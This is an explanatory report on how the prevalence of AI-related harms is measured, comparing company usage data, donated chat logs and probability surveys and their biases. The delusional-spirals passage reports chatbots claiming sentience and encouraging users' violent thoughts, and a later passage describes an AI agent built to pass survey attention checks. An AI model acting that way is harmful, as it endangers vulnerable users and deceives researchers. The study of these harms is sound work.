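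More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that standard treats a "severe" rating from the classifier as agreeing with a "moderate" rating from a human. The confidence interval for the 0.048% estimate, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error, not for the classifier's mistakes.

Anthropic's percentages are shares of conversations, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's shares of users. Someone who starts twenty conversations in a week counts twenty times in Anthropic's figures. The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If programmers moved to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if the remaining conversations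 were unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe potential became more common. They draw no conclusion about the cause, because the mix of people who sent feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on complaints would miss many of them.

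### What the records leave out

The main advantage of usage data is its size. In a survey of 5,000 people, a condition that affects 0.15% would turn up in seven or eight, too few to compare men with women or one month with the next. Among ChatGPT's users, the same share is more than a million people. Companies can also repeat the count every week and quickly see whether a new model has changed the rate. And they don't depend on anyone's memory, because the transcripts contain the chatbot's exact words.

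However, the number of accounts can differ from the number of people, because some people have several accounts, some families share one, and others use a chatbot without logging in. If every user had two accounts but discussed suicide on only one of them, the share of accounts with signs of suicidal intent would be half the share of people. Users' ages are also uncertain. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that outsiders do not know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, or how often its systems fail to alert parents when they should.

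The company also can't see what happens after a conversation ends. In the earlier example of the woman whose sister found her chat, OpenAI or Anthropic would see only that she had stopped writing. She might be in hospital, feel better or have switched to another chatbot. Users also stop writing when they die by suicide or cancel their subscription, so a lack of new messages doesn't show what happened.

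When someone uses an AI product for fraud, the company's usage data covers the scammer rather than the victim, who receives a cloned voice or a fake photograph and may never have used the product that made it. A company can count the accounts it bans for running scams, but one such account may have defrauded nobody or thousands of people. Sharma and colleagues were studying harm to users, so their screening step removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent.

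Companies also choose their own definitions, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites two analyses of about a million conversations each. In one, 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025 were about relationships and personal reflection. In the other, users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of Claude conversations from spring 2026. Claude's users may raise personal problems more often, or "guidance" may be a wider category. A company can also change a definition between reports, or stop reporting a figure that has become embarrassing.

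### Checks from outside

Independent researchers can obtain chat logs by asking users for them. ChatGPT lets people export their complete history, and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives them a right to a copy of their data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users requested their data under that right and donated it. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan contributed 202,590 conversations for payment.

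Most people don't donate their chats when asked. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on an earlier study in which only 767 of 2,884 participants donated their ChatGPT history, although all 2,884 were regular users and experienced survey-takers. People who donate also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) collected logs from 237 Character.AI users and found that people with higher well-being were less likely to donate, while single people and those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to.

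Such differences can badly distort a prevalence estimate. Suppose 5% of users are in distress, and 40% of them donate, compared with 20% of everyone else. Distressed people would then make up 9.5% of donors, almost twice their true share. *The Rise of AI Companions* adjusted for this with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model can only correct for characteristics that the researchers measured.

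There are also too few donated logs to check a weekly rate of 0.15%, since 767 donors would include about one case in a single week. The logs are more useful for estimating a yearly rate from a weekly one, because each export covers a long period. If the 1,252 donors in the four countries had averaged 50 weeks of use each, a weekly rate of 0.15% would mean about 94 weeks with signs of suicidal planning across all donors. Researchers could then see whether those weeks belonged to five people or ninety. The answer would hold only for people like the donors, but it would narrow the possible range for the yearly rate, which is now 0.15% to 7.8%.

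Logs from people who came to harm can show how a conversation went wrong. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users, many of whom they found through a support group. A language model labelled the messages, and the team compared its labels with their own on a sample of 560. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the team's agreement with the model was 0.57, close to the 0.61 they reached with each other.

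The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. These percentages don't measure how common delusional spirals are, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusions. But their labelling tool is public, so other researchers could apply the same definitions to a broader sample.

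The EU's Digital Services Act also lets vetted researchers request internal data, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, so it covers only chatbot services with that status. The AI Act and its code of practice require providers of high-risk systems and of the riskiest general-purpose models to monitor their products after release. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither document specifies how providers should analyse the data, so two companies could both comply and still produce figures that can't be compared.

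The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027, and requires the office to post the data online. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the definition of a companion chatbot as a system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, with some exemptions.

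The reports must describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. They must also include how many times it referred users to crisis services, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that the reports must not contain users' personal information.

A company's referral count measures how often its software showed users a helpline number, not how many users were at risk. A count of 100,000 could mean that 100,000 users saw the number once or that 5,000 saw it twenty times. The count will also rise when the company gains users or makes its detector more sensitive. A company whose detector misses most suicidal users would report fewer referrals than a careful competitor of the same size.

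## How does a probability survey produce a national estimate?

A probability survey starts from the whole population, unlike an incident database or a company's records. Researchers question only a small part of that population, so the estimate depends on how they choose those people and how many of them answer.

Disrupting Harm, a project on the sexual exploitation of children through technology, shows how this works for an AI harm. UNICEF runs it with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network of organisations that fight child sexual exploitation. The first round of surveys, in 2020 and 2021, came before generative AI was widely used. During the second round, in 2024 and 2025, interviewers asked children whether someone had used AI to make fake sexual images of them.

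### From a map to a percentage

Researchers first need a sampling frame, which is a list or map that covers the population. Where a reliable address list exists, they can randomly select homes from it directly. Elsewhere, they divide a map into small areas and randomly select some of those.

*Technology mediation in child sexual exploitation and abuse in Africa and Asia* (Ghai, Vuorre and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for the first round. In each of 12 countries, the survey team drew 100 areas at random, giving populous areas a proportionally higher chance. An area with twice as many households is twice as likely to enter the sample, but each of its households is then half as likely to be visited, so households in large and small areas have the same overall chance of selection. Within each area, interviewers started from a random point, usually near a landmark such as a church,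 mosque or bridge, and followed a random route to select households. They then looked for a child aged 12 to 17 who had used the internet in the past three months.

The second-round survey in Brazil worked in much the same way. According to Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026), interviewers asked most questions aloud, but the children typed their answers about sexual violence into a tablet themselves. That gave them some privacy from the interviewer and anyone else in the room.

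After the interviews, researchers weight the answers because some people were more likely to be selected than others. If an interviewer picks one adult at random at each address, someone who lives alone is certain to be picked, while someone who lives with three other adults has a one-in-four chance. The second person's answers should therefore count four times as much. Researchers then usually adjust the weights again so that the sample matches official figures for age, sex and region, since some groups respond less often than others.

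The estimate is the weighted share of people who report the harm. Its 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved it. If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure, provided that nothing but chance had gone wrong. For a simple random sample of n people and a share p:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In Brazil, 3% of 993 children reported a fake sexual image made with AI. The formula gives a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 1.9% to 4.1%. The size of the country hardly affects this margin. A survey of 1,000 children is almost equally precise in Brazil and Montenegro, even though each sampled child represents about 16,000 others in Brazil and fewer than 50 in Montenegro.

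Real surveys are less precise than the formula suggests. Children in the same neighbourhood tend to have similar experiences, so ten interviews there are less informative than ten across the country. Unequal weights also add noise, because a few people can move the result. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. For clustering alone, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

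Here m is the number of interviews per area and ρ is the correlation between people in the same area. Ten interviews per area and a correlation of 0.05 give a design effect of 1.45. Ghai and colleagues' published intervals for any technology-facilitated abuse imply design effects of about 1.6 in Vietnam and 1.3 in the Philippines. A design effect of 1.5 increases the margin of error by 22% and widens the Brazilian interval to between 1.7% and 4.3%.

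### How many interviews does a rare harm need?

A sample of 1,000 is enough to show that a harm affects about 3% of people. Rarer harms need far more interviews. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% and a government wants to know it to within 0.1 percentage points. Rearranging the formula gives:

n = 1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.001² ≈ 19,100

With a design effect of 1.5, the number of interviews needed rises to about 28,700. Halving the margin of error again, to 0.05 points, would require four times as many. The table shows how many interviews a survey needs to estimate different rates to within a fifth of their value.

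| True rate | Margin of error | Simple random sample | Design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 860 | 1,300 |
| 3% | 0.6 points | 3,100 | 4,700 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 points | 19,100 | 28,700 |
| 0.15% | 0.03 points | 63,900 | 95,900 |

The last row uses the rate from OpenAI's weekly estimate for signs of suicidal planning.

A harm can exist in a population even if a survey finds no cases of it. If the true rate were 0.3%, a random sample of 1,000 people would still contain no cases about 5% of the time, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. When a survey finds no cases, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is therefore roughly three divided by the number of interviews.

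Small samples are a serious problem for subgroups, because the precision of a subgroup's estimate depends on how many of its members were surveyed. A sample of 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 includes only about 167 13-year-olds. If none of them reports a harm, the true rate at that age could still be 1.8%. If five do, the estimate is 3%, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 7%. A survey of 29,000 people aged 13 and over would not help much, since perhaps one in 70, or about 400, would be 13. If 0.5% of those children had experienced the harm, the survey would include about two cases.

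Researchers can pool data from several countries or years to compare ages. Ghai and colleagues combined nearly 12,000 children from 12 countries and found that technology-facilitated abuse affected 11% of 12-year-olds and 22% of 17-year-olds, with intervals three to four percentage points wide. They could make this comparison because the harm was common, but could not have done so for a harm that affects one child in 200.

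Researchers can also interview extra people from a small group and then give each of their answers less weight in the national estimate, but there may not be enough people to interview. *How do people feel about AI?* reports on a 2024 UK survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers wanted at least 380 Black respondents, but the panel they used had only 353 Black members, and 198 took part. Even if none of those 198 had suffered a particular harm, the rate among Black people in the UK could still be as high as 1.5%.

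### Two meanings of "nationally representative"

Researchers use the term "nationally representative" for random samples and also for opt-in panels that resemble the population. Incogni (2026), a company that sells privacy services, applies it to 10,000 American women who filled in an online questionnaire, with quotas for age, ethnicity and place of residence. Australia's eSafety Commissioner recruited 5,304 adults from three non-probability panels and set loose quotas "to best reflect a nationally representative sample" (*Australian Adults Online Methodology Report*, 2025). UNICEF and the Ada Lovelace Institute use the term for samples that began with random selection.

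A sample can be called representative because it has the right mix of people on a few measured characteristics, or because the researchers chose whom to approach at random. A sample with the right mix of ages and regions, like the George Mason University sample, may still not be typical in how its members use AI.

Suppose that 10% of adults use chatbots heavily, and that 3% of those heavy users suffer some harm, compared with 0.2% of other adults. The national rate would be 0.48%. People who join online panels spend a lot of time online, so suppose that 30% of the panel are heavy users. The panel's rate would be 1.04%, more than twice the national rate. If heavy users are over-represented to the same degree at every age and in every region, weighting by age and region does not correct the estimate. With 10,000 interviews, the confidence interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.2% and exclude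 the true rate.

Researchers could weight such a panel by chatbot use, if a random survey had already measured how common that use is. This would remove the error in the example, but panel members might also be lonelier than average, or more willing to try a risky investment. Researchers cannot tell from the panel's own data how much these differences affect the estimate.

A random sample also needs corrections when many people refuse, so the contrast is less sharp in practice than in textbooks. Still, it includes people who would never have volunteered, and the researchers know how many of those they approached did not take part. (Opt-in panels also attract bogus respondents, who can be especially damaging to estimates of rare harms.)

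### UNICEF's count of sexual deepfakes

The second round of Disrupting Harm produced the best-known survey estimate of an AI harm. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (February 2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was one child in 25. Interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet-using children in each country, sampling from areas where 91% to 100% of the population lived. UNICEF calculated the total by combining the percentage of surveyed children affected in each country with population figures and the estimated share of children who use the internet.

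According to the appendix to UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), published in September, interviewers asked children, "In the past year, how often have these things happened to you?" One item was "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Children chose an answer from "never" to "very often", and UNICEF counted every answer except "never" as a yes.

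The September report covers nine second-round countries and gives an estimate of 1.1 million children. The last column below is a rough calculation based on an assumed 1,000 answers per country, without the weights.

| Country | Share of internet-using children | Estimated number | Approximate yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,277 | 43 |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,364 | 41 |
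| Brazil | 3.0% | 501,666 | 30 |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 95,968 | 22 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 179,625 | 14 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,468 | 12 |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,195 | 6 |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,254 | 6 |
| Montenegro | 0.4% | 195 | 4 |

Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico account for 86% of the total, so it depends mostly on the answers of about 56 children. Extrapolating from a small number of answers is normal in a sample survey, but it makes the total uncertain. With a design effect of 1.5, the interval for the nine countries runs from about 0.8 million to 1.4 million.

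UNICEF's claim of "at least 1.2 million" is therefore too strong. UNICEF has good reason to expect missed cases, because children may not know that a fake image of them exists, and some will not admit to it even when answering on a tablet. But chance could have made the estimate too high, and some children may have said yes by mistake. For example, one young woman from Montenegro told the project's interviewers that someone had put her head on another person's body. A child who sees such a picture can hardly tell whether it was made with AI or ordinary editing software.

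In North Macedonia, most children who reported an AI image seem to have reported another form of abuse too. There, 9.4% of children reported at least one of the seven forms that both rounds covered. Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm in North Macedonia* (2026) also counts AI images, which raises the figure only to 10%, even though 4.3% of children reported such images. The people who make the deepfakes may also harass the child in other ways, or a few children may have ticked yes to every item.

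UNICEF warns against ranking the countries, because children's willingness to disclose abuse varies. The gap between North Macedonia and Serbia is too large to be due to chance, but it could reflect a difference in how willing children are to report abuse. In North Macedonia, 88% of the children who had suffered technology-facilitated abuse had told someone about it, which Safe Online describes as higher than in many other countries in the project.

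The estimate also depends on the case definition. From the same first-round interviews in the Philippines, Ghai and colleagues estimate that 29% of internet-using children had suffered technology-facilitated abuse in the past year, while UNICEF estimates 42.5%. UNICEF's figure is higher even though it covers seven forms of abuse and Ghai and colleagues cover nine. Ghai and colleagues count an incident only if the child said it happened on social media or in an online game, while UNICEF applies that test to only three of its seven forms. The gap of more than 13 points is much larger than the margin of error on the 29%, which is about three points.

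Safe Online cautions that the Brazilian survey was not meant to measure prevalence, although in the same report it converts the overall result into an estimate of 3 million abused children. The percentages are best read as the share of internet-using children who were willing to report the listed experiences. The AI question is still a good model for other surveys because it specifies the harm, the victim and the period.

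### A good sample with a loose question

The Ada–Turing survey drew its sample from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research recruits by random selection. The researchers invited 5,650 panel members at random, and 3,513 (62%) took part. Most answered online, but 222 who did not use the internet or preferred the telephone answered by phone. The researchers weighted the results to correct for unequal chances of selection and for non-response, and to match the UK population.

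The survey's best-known result on harm is that 67% of the public had experienced AI-related harm at least a few times. The question, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes as about "online harms that may have been AI-generated", covered financial fraud or scams, deepfake images or videos, false information, and content promoting violence, abuse or hate. False information was the most common, at 61%, followed by fraud and deepfakes at 58% each.

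The random sample is so large that the margin of error on the 67% is only about two points. But the answers do not separate victims from onlookers. People who lost a pension to a cloned voice, deleted a scam email or laughed at a fake video of a politician could all truthfully report an encounter. The percentages also don't refer to any particular period, so they cannot give an annual rate.

Survey answers also cannot show that AI was involved. For each of the four harms, at least 20% of people were unsure whether what they had seen was AI-generated. Those who were sure may have been wrong, since a written scam looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The results for deepfakes varied with age, reaching 85% among 18-to-24-year-olds, perhaps largely because young people spend more time where such videos circulate.

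The question gives a rough idea of how many people believe they have come across harmful AI content. To measure fraud, the researchers would have had to ask whether respondents had lost money in the past 12 months, how much, and what made them think AI was involved. A larger sample would not have made up for omitting these questions.

A correct percentage can still be converted into the wrong number of people. The same survey found that 7% of the public had used a mental health chatbot. Seven percent of UK adults is nearly four million people, but the report equates the figure with about two million.

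### Who is missing?

A confidence interval does not account for people who refuse to take part. In Brazil, the response rate was 53%. Suppose the 3% estimate for AI images is correct for the children who took part. The overall rate would be 4.4% if the rate among the missing 47% were 6%, and 2.1% if it were 1%. Non-response could therefore shift the estimate about as much as chance could. Interviewing more children would not reduce this error if the same kinds of families kept refusing.

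Some children also drop out partway through the survey. The Brazilian sample had 1,029 children, but the results on abuse are based on 993. The 36 children left out of those results outnumber the 30 or so who reported an AI image. If a third of those 36 had had the same experience, the rate would rise from 3% to about 4%.

The 62% response rate for UK surveys on the random panel covers only the last stage, when panel members are invited to take a survey. People who declined to join the panel could not be invited, so the rate doesn't count them.

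Other people are missing because the sampling frame leaves them out. The Brazilian survey covered only permanent private households, which excluded children in institutions or on the street. It also excluded areas that were unsafe or inaccessible for interviewers, where 5% of the population lives. In Indonesia, the areas that interviewers could reach in the first round contained only 76% of the population.

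Disrupting Harm also leaves out children who don't use the internet. Ghai and colleagues assume that these children cannot suffer technology-facilitated abuse, but acknowledge that they cannot test this. The assumption is especially weak for deepfakes, because a classmate can photograph a child who has never been online and make one from the picture.

Household surveys leave out adults in hospitals and prisons and people without homes. These groups are small, but they may account for a large share of the serious cases. If 10,000 of a country's one million adults are in these groups, and 5% of them have suffered a harm compared with 0.5% of adults in ordinary households, the country has 5,450 cases. Even a perfect household survey would miss 500 of those cases, or about 9%, by leaving out 1% of adults.

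The worst-affected people in ordinary households may be hard to reach too. Someone who spends most of the day with an AI companion may not answer the door, and a fraud victim may be wary of a stranger who asks about money. Parents can also prevent an interview. The first round of Disrupting Harm required consent from both the child and a caregiver, and some of the abusers were relatives.

A household survey that asks about the past 12 months can include people who were in hospital earlier in the year but are home by the time of the interview. It can't include anyone who has died, so it can estimate how many people attempted suicide and survived, but researchers need other records to count suicide deaths.

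## Why do surveys overstate rare harms, and can the error be corrected?

False answers distort a survey's estimate of a rare harm just as false flags distort a company's count. Suppose that 0.5% of adults suffered some harm in the past year. When an interviewer asks, 90% of them say so, and 1.5% of everyone else wrongly says yes. In a survey of 10,000 people, the answers would be:

| | People | Say yes | Say no |
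|---|---|---|---|
| Suffered the harm | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Did not suffer it | 9,950 | 149 | 9,801 |
| Total | 10,000 | 194 | 9,806 |

The estimate comes to 1.9%, nearly four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the yes answers are false.

The survey in this example overstates the harm even though victims answer wrongly more often than everyone else (10% against 1.5%), because only 50 people could fail to report a harm, while 9,950 could report one by mistake. With these error rates, the mistakes would cancel out only if about 13% of people had suffered the harm. The same survey would overstate any rarer harm and understate any more common one.

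Even if all 50 victims denied the harm, the estimate would be 1.5%, three times the true rate. Interviewing more people would reduce the margin of error but not this bias. The survey would also understate growth in the harm. If the true rate doubled to 1%, the estimate would rise by only about a quarter, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

This error could have inflated UNICEF's deepfake estimates for Montenegro and Serbia, which rest on about four and six yes answers respectively. If one child in 200 wrongly answered yes, that would produce about five false reports in each country.

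### The dispute over defensive gun use

Researchers have argued about this problem for decades in studies of how often Americans use guns to defend themselves. *Armed Resistance to Crime* (Kleck and Gertz, 1995) estimated that they do so 2.2 to 2.5 million times a year. In early 1993, interviewers telephoned 4,977 randomly selected adults and asked whether anyone in the household had used a gun for protection in the past five years, even without firing it. If so, they asked whether it had happened in the past 12 months, who had done it and what had taken place. About 1.33% of respondents, equivalent to 66 people, said they had personally used a gun this way within the year.

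The National Crime Victimization Survey, in which US government interviewers ask households about crimes against them, gives a far lower figure. *Incidence of Defensive Firearm Use by US Crime Victims, 1987 Through 1990* (McDowall and Wiersema, 1994) estimates an average of 64,615 incidents a year from its data.

The two surveys ask different questions. The government interviewers ask about self-protection only if someone has reported a crime, and they never ask directly about guns. Kleck and Gertz argue that this misses most cases. The interviewers work on behalf of the Justice Department and know the respondent's name and address, while many people who defend themselves with a gun are carrying it illegally. But the design also guards against false reports, because a respondent has to describe a crime first and then volunteer that they used a gun.

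In 1997 David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, argued that the estimate of 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year was far too high. In one example, he assumed that only two of the roughly 5,000 respondents had really used a gun in self-defence and that 1.3% of the others wrongly said they had. That would mean 64 false reports and an estimate 33 times the true figure. Hemenway also found that the results conflicted with outside data. The survey implied more defensive gun uses during burglaries than the total number of burglaries of occupied homes estimated by a separate government survey. It also implied that about 207,000 attackers were wounded or killed each year, which did not fit emergency room figures.

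Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, replied that a false report was hard to keep up. A respondent had to give up to 19 consistent answers about the incident, and a supervisor phoned back everyone who reported one, while someone who wanted to hide an incident only had to say "no". They rejected the comparison with burglaries because the government survey misses many crimes, and the comparison with emergency rooms because wounded criminals avoid hospitals.

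They also offered a rival example, in which 5,000 interviews produce 48 true reports and 10 false ones, while another 48 people conceal a real incident. The survey would then understate the true rate of 1.92%. The share of people without the experience who report it anyway, or the false-yes rate, is about 0.2% in this example and 1.3% in Hemenway's. The dispute is largely about which figure is closer to the actual false-yes rate, which neither side had measured.

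Kleck and Gertz cite drug tests as evidence that people conceal illegal behaviour. In one study of 114 people under arrest, 85 tested positive for cocaine, and 61 of those had denied using it. None of the 29 who tested negative had claimed to use it. The study is good evidence of concealment but provides little evidence about false reports, because only those 29 people could have made a false claim. Finding no false claims in a group that small is compatible with a false-yes rate of up to 10%.

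Later surveys have not settled the matter. Kleck and Gertz cite another large national survey that produced an estimate of 2.45 million. This makes it unlikely that their own result was a sampling accident, but a similar survey would attract similar false answers. *Defensive Gun Uses*, which also analyses a national telephone survey, warns that a small proportion of false reports can greatly inflate the estimate even if respondents report none of the real cases.

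Anestis, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use*, surveyed 8,009 members of a randomly recruited panel and analysed the 3,000 with access to a gun. About 20 of them said that in the past year they had shown a gun to someone who was threatening them. Anestis and colleagues call estimates in the millions implausible, but 20 out of 8,009 would still correspond to roughly 650,000 American adults, ten times the government survey's figure. Careless answers from one respondent in 400 would be enough to produce that estimate.

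### Bogus respondents

Online opt-in panels also attract bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and take as many surveys as possible for the rewards. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of removing them from a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 people. The sample came from an online marketplace, as did the sample for George Mason University's survey on AI and mental health.

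The first method used four trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly "no". Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built. Nine percent reported receiving payments in 2023 from an agency that closed in 1920, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of the four questions.

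The second was a commercial screening service that checks people's answers and devices before a survey begins. The third was to ask respondents for their name and address and keep only those who matched a record in a national voter file. Mercer then compared how many of the remaining people said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, which hardly anyone could truthfully do.

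| Screening method | Respondents kept | Yes to at least 10 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,114 | 7% |
| Trap questions | 9,151 | 1% |
| Commercial screening | 5,745 | 2% |
| Match with voter file | 3,977 | 12% |

Matching with the voter file made the sample worse because it removed mostly genuine respondents. About half the sample declined to give a name and address, and only 3% of those people said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, though the details may not have been their own.

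In an earlier Pew study, from 2023, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% of respondents in panels recruited by random sampling. SSRS, a company that runs a randomly recruited panel, reports a similar gap. No more than 1% of its panel failed any single quality check, while nearly 9% of an opt-in sample failed two or more.

Recruiting people offline by random sampling greatly reduces the error from bogus respondents, but researchers studying rare harms still have to check the yes answers. If 1% of a sample said yes to almost everything, a harm with a true rate of 0.5% would appear to affect about 1.5% of people. Mercer describes polls that recruit this way as "generally immune" to bogus respondents, which is reasonable for opinion polls but too optimistic for rare harms.

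False answers are especially common among respondents who claim to be young, perhaps because survey companies are keen to recruit young people. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Another organisation's opt-in poll found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly selected panel and got 3%. Young people are also the group researchers worry about most with chatbots.

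Bogus respondents can make a harmless activity look dangerous. Suppose that 5% of people use an AI companion every day, that 0.5% have injured themselves, and that the two are unrelated. If a survey includes 9,900 honest respondents and 100 who say yes to everything, about 17% of the apparent companion users will report an injury, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. A researcher might conclude that companions increase the risk more than thirtyfold.

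Something similar happened during the pandemic. In a CDC survey of an opt-in panel in 2020, 4% of Americans said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey with extra checks. They concluded that every report of swallowing a cleaning product came from a careless or inattentive respondent or from someone who tended to say yes regardless of the question. (Some of the team work for CloudResearch, which sells screening tools, including the one that Mercer tested.)

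### Surveys completed by AI

Many quality checks only catch bogus respondents who answer carelessly. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that gave coherent, plausible survey answers and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Westwood warns that someone could use such agents to manipulate opinion poll results.

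This shows that AI can take surveys, but not that it often does. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that looked for signs of AI answers in real samples. The study classed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers as probably not written by a human. At a thirteenth supplier, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the share was around 16% of 400 responses. The researchers suspected that those came from old-fashioned scripts, because the answers were poor and modern chatbots did better than people on nearly all of the study's measures.

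Prolific, a survey company, funded the study and developed the detection tool. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test the tool. In Prolific's test, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. A test of that size can't rule out a false-flag rate of 2%, so the responses flagged at the 12 suppliers could all have come from people. The tool might also miss AI agents unlike the ones in the test. The study recruited people with high approval ratings, so less carefully chosen samples may contain more AI responses.

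AI respondents could lower estimates of rare harms rather than inflate them, because an agent that imitates a typical person would usually deny having suffered one. Random recruitment limits the error in either direction, since nobody can sign up for thousands of places on the panel, but a panel member could still let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire.

### Removing false answers

Trap questions are cheap and remove most of the people who say yes to everything, but they are less effective against other kinds of carelessness. In Mercer's survey, respondents were on average seven percentage points more likely to choose an answer when it appeared first in the list. Trap questions reduced this to three points. They also can't detect honest mistakes, such as a fraud victim's belief that a human caller was an AI voice.

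SSRS looks for unusual combinations of answers instead. It trains an algorithm on a random sample, then removes opt-in respondents whose answers do not fit the patterns the algorithm learned. This reduced the share who claimed to receive three particular government benefits at once from about 7% to 3%, although the true share is practically zero. The algorithm was much less effective without a random sample to learn from.

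For a rare harm, it makes more sense to check every yes answer. Litman and colleagues asked people who reported drinking bleach whether they had really done so or had chosen the answer by mistake. They asked those who confirmed it whether they had done it intentionally, and then had them describe it in their own words. Suppose such questions removed 90% of the false reports and 5% of the true ones in the example at the start of this section. About 43 true reports and 15 false ones would remain, and the estimate would fall from 1.9% to 0.58%, close to the true 0.5%.

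These follow-up questions miss victims who said no at the start. Respondents may also learn that a yes leads to more questions and begin to say no to save time. A questionnaire can avoid this by asking about all the harms first and leaving the details until later. Detailed questions do not guarantee true answers, as the gun dispute shows. Kleck and Gertz found problems with only 26 of their 222 accounts of defensive gun use, and leaving those out still gave an estimate of about 2.2 million uses a year.

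People can also report a real event from before the survey period because they remember it as more recent than it was, which is called telescoping. If events happen at a steady rate and people asked about the past 12 months include everything from the past 14, the estimate will be 17% too high. Forgetting lowers the estimate, and people forget more events when the period is longer.

Researchers can reduce telescoping through bounded recall, which involves interviewing the same people twice, say six months apart. The second interview covers only the time since the first, and the interviewer can leave out any event that the person has already reported. The US victimisation survey uses a version of this method, in which interviewers return to the same households every six months. Bounded recall costs more than a single interview, and some people drop out in between. A cheaper option is to ask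 about the time since a memorable date, such as New Year's Day.

Bounded recall doesn't correct reports of events that never happened. False answers can even make a short recall period look better than it is. Kleck and Gertz obtained a higher annual rate from their one-year question than from their five-year question and concluded that people had forgotten older incidents. But if 1% of respondents falsely say yes whatever the period, they add 1 percentage point to the annual rate from a one-year question and only 0.2 points to the rate from a five-year question.

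Researchers can sometimes identify false answers by checking them against outside evidence. Litman and colleagues describe a national study of American adolescents in which 253 people wrote on a questionnaire that they had used an artificial limb for over a year. Interviewers who later met them could confirm only two. Records can also show that a total is implausible. If 4% of American adults had drunk or gargled bleach, that would be about ten million people. Poison centres received about 28,000 calls about disinfectants in the first three months of 2020, only 3,000 more than a year earlier, and half of the calls were about children under five.

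The absence of a medical record is weaker evidence that a harm didn't happen if people tend to keep that harm to themselves. Someone who cuts their arm after talking to a chatbot, for example, may never see a doctor. Researchers also need a person's permission to check their records, and Mercer's experience with the voter file shows that people who agree may be less reliable than those who refuse.

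Finally, researchers can leave the false answers in and correct the total, using the same formula that corrects a company's classifier. The result is just as sensitive to the assumed error rate. If researchers assumed a false-yes rate of 1.8% in the opening example instead of the true 1.5%, they would estimate the harm's prevalence at 0.16% instead of 0.5%. The yes rates for Mercer's four trap questions ranged from 6% to 10%, so a false-yes rate measured on one question may not apply to another. For a harm this rare, checking the yes answers individually is safer than subtracting an assumed error.

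### Harms that people hide

Trap questions and follow-ups can lower an estimate that is too high, but they can't detect harms that people are too ashamed to report. Kleck and Gertz cite a study that shows how much people can conceal. Hair tests found cocaine in 56.8% of a group of young people under arrest, but only 7.4% had admitted using it. People who have injured themselves or sent their savings to a fraudster may be just as reluctant to talk about it.

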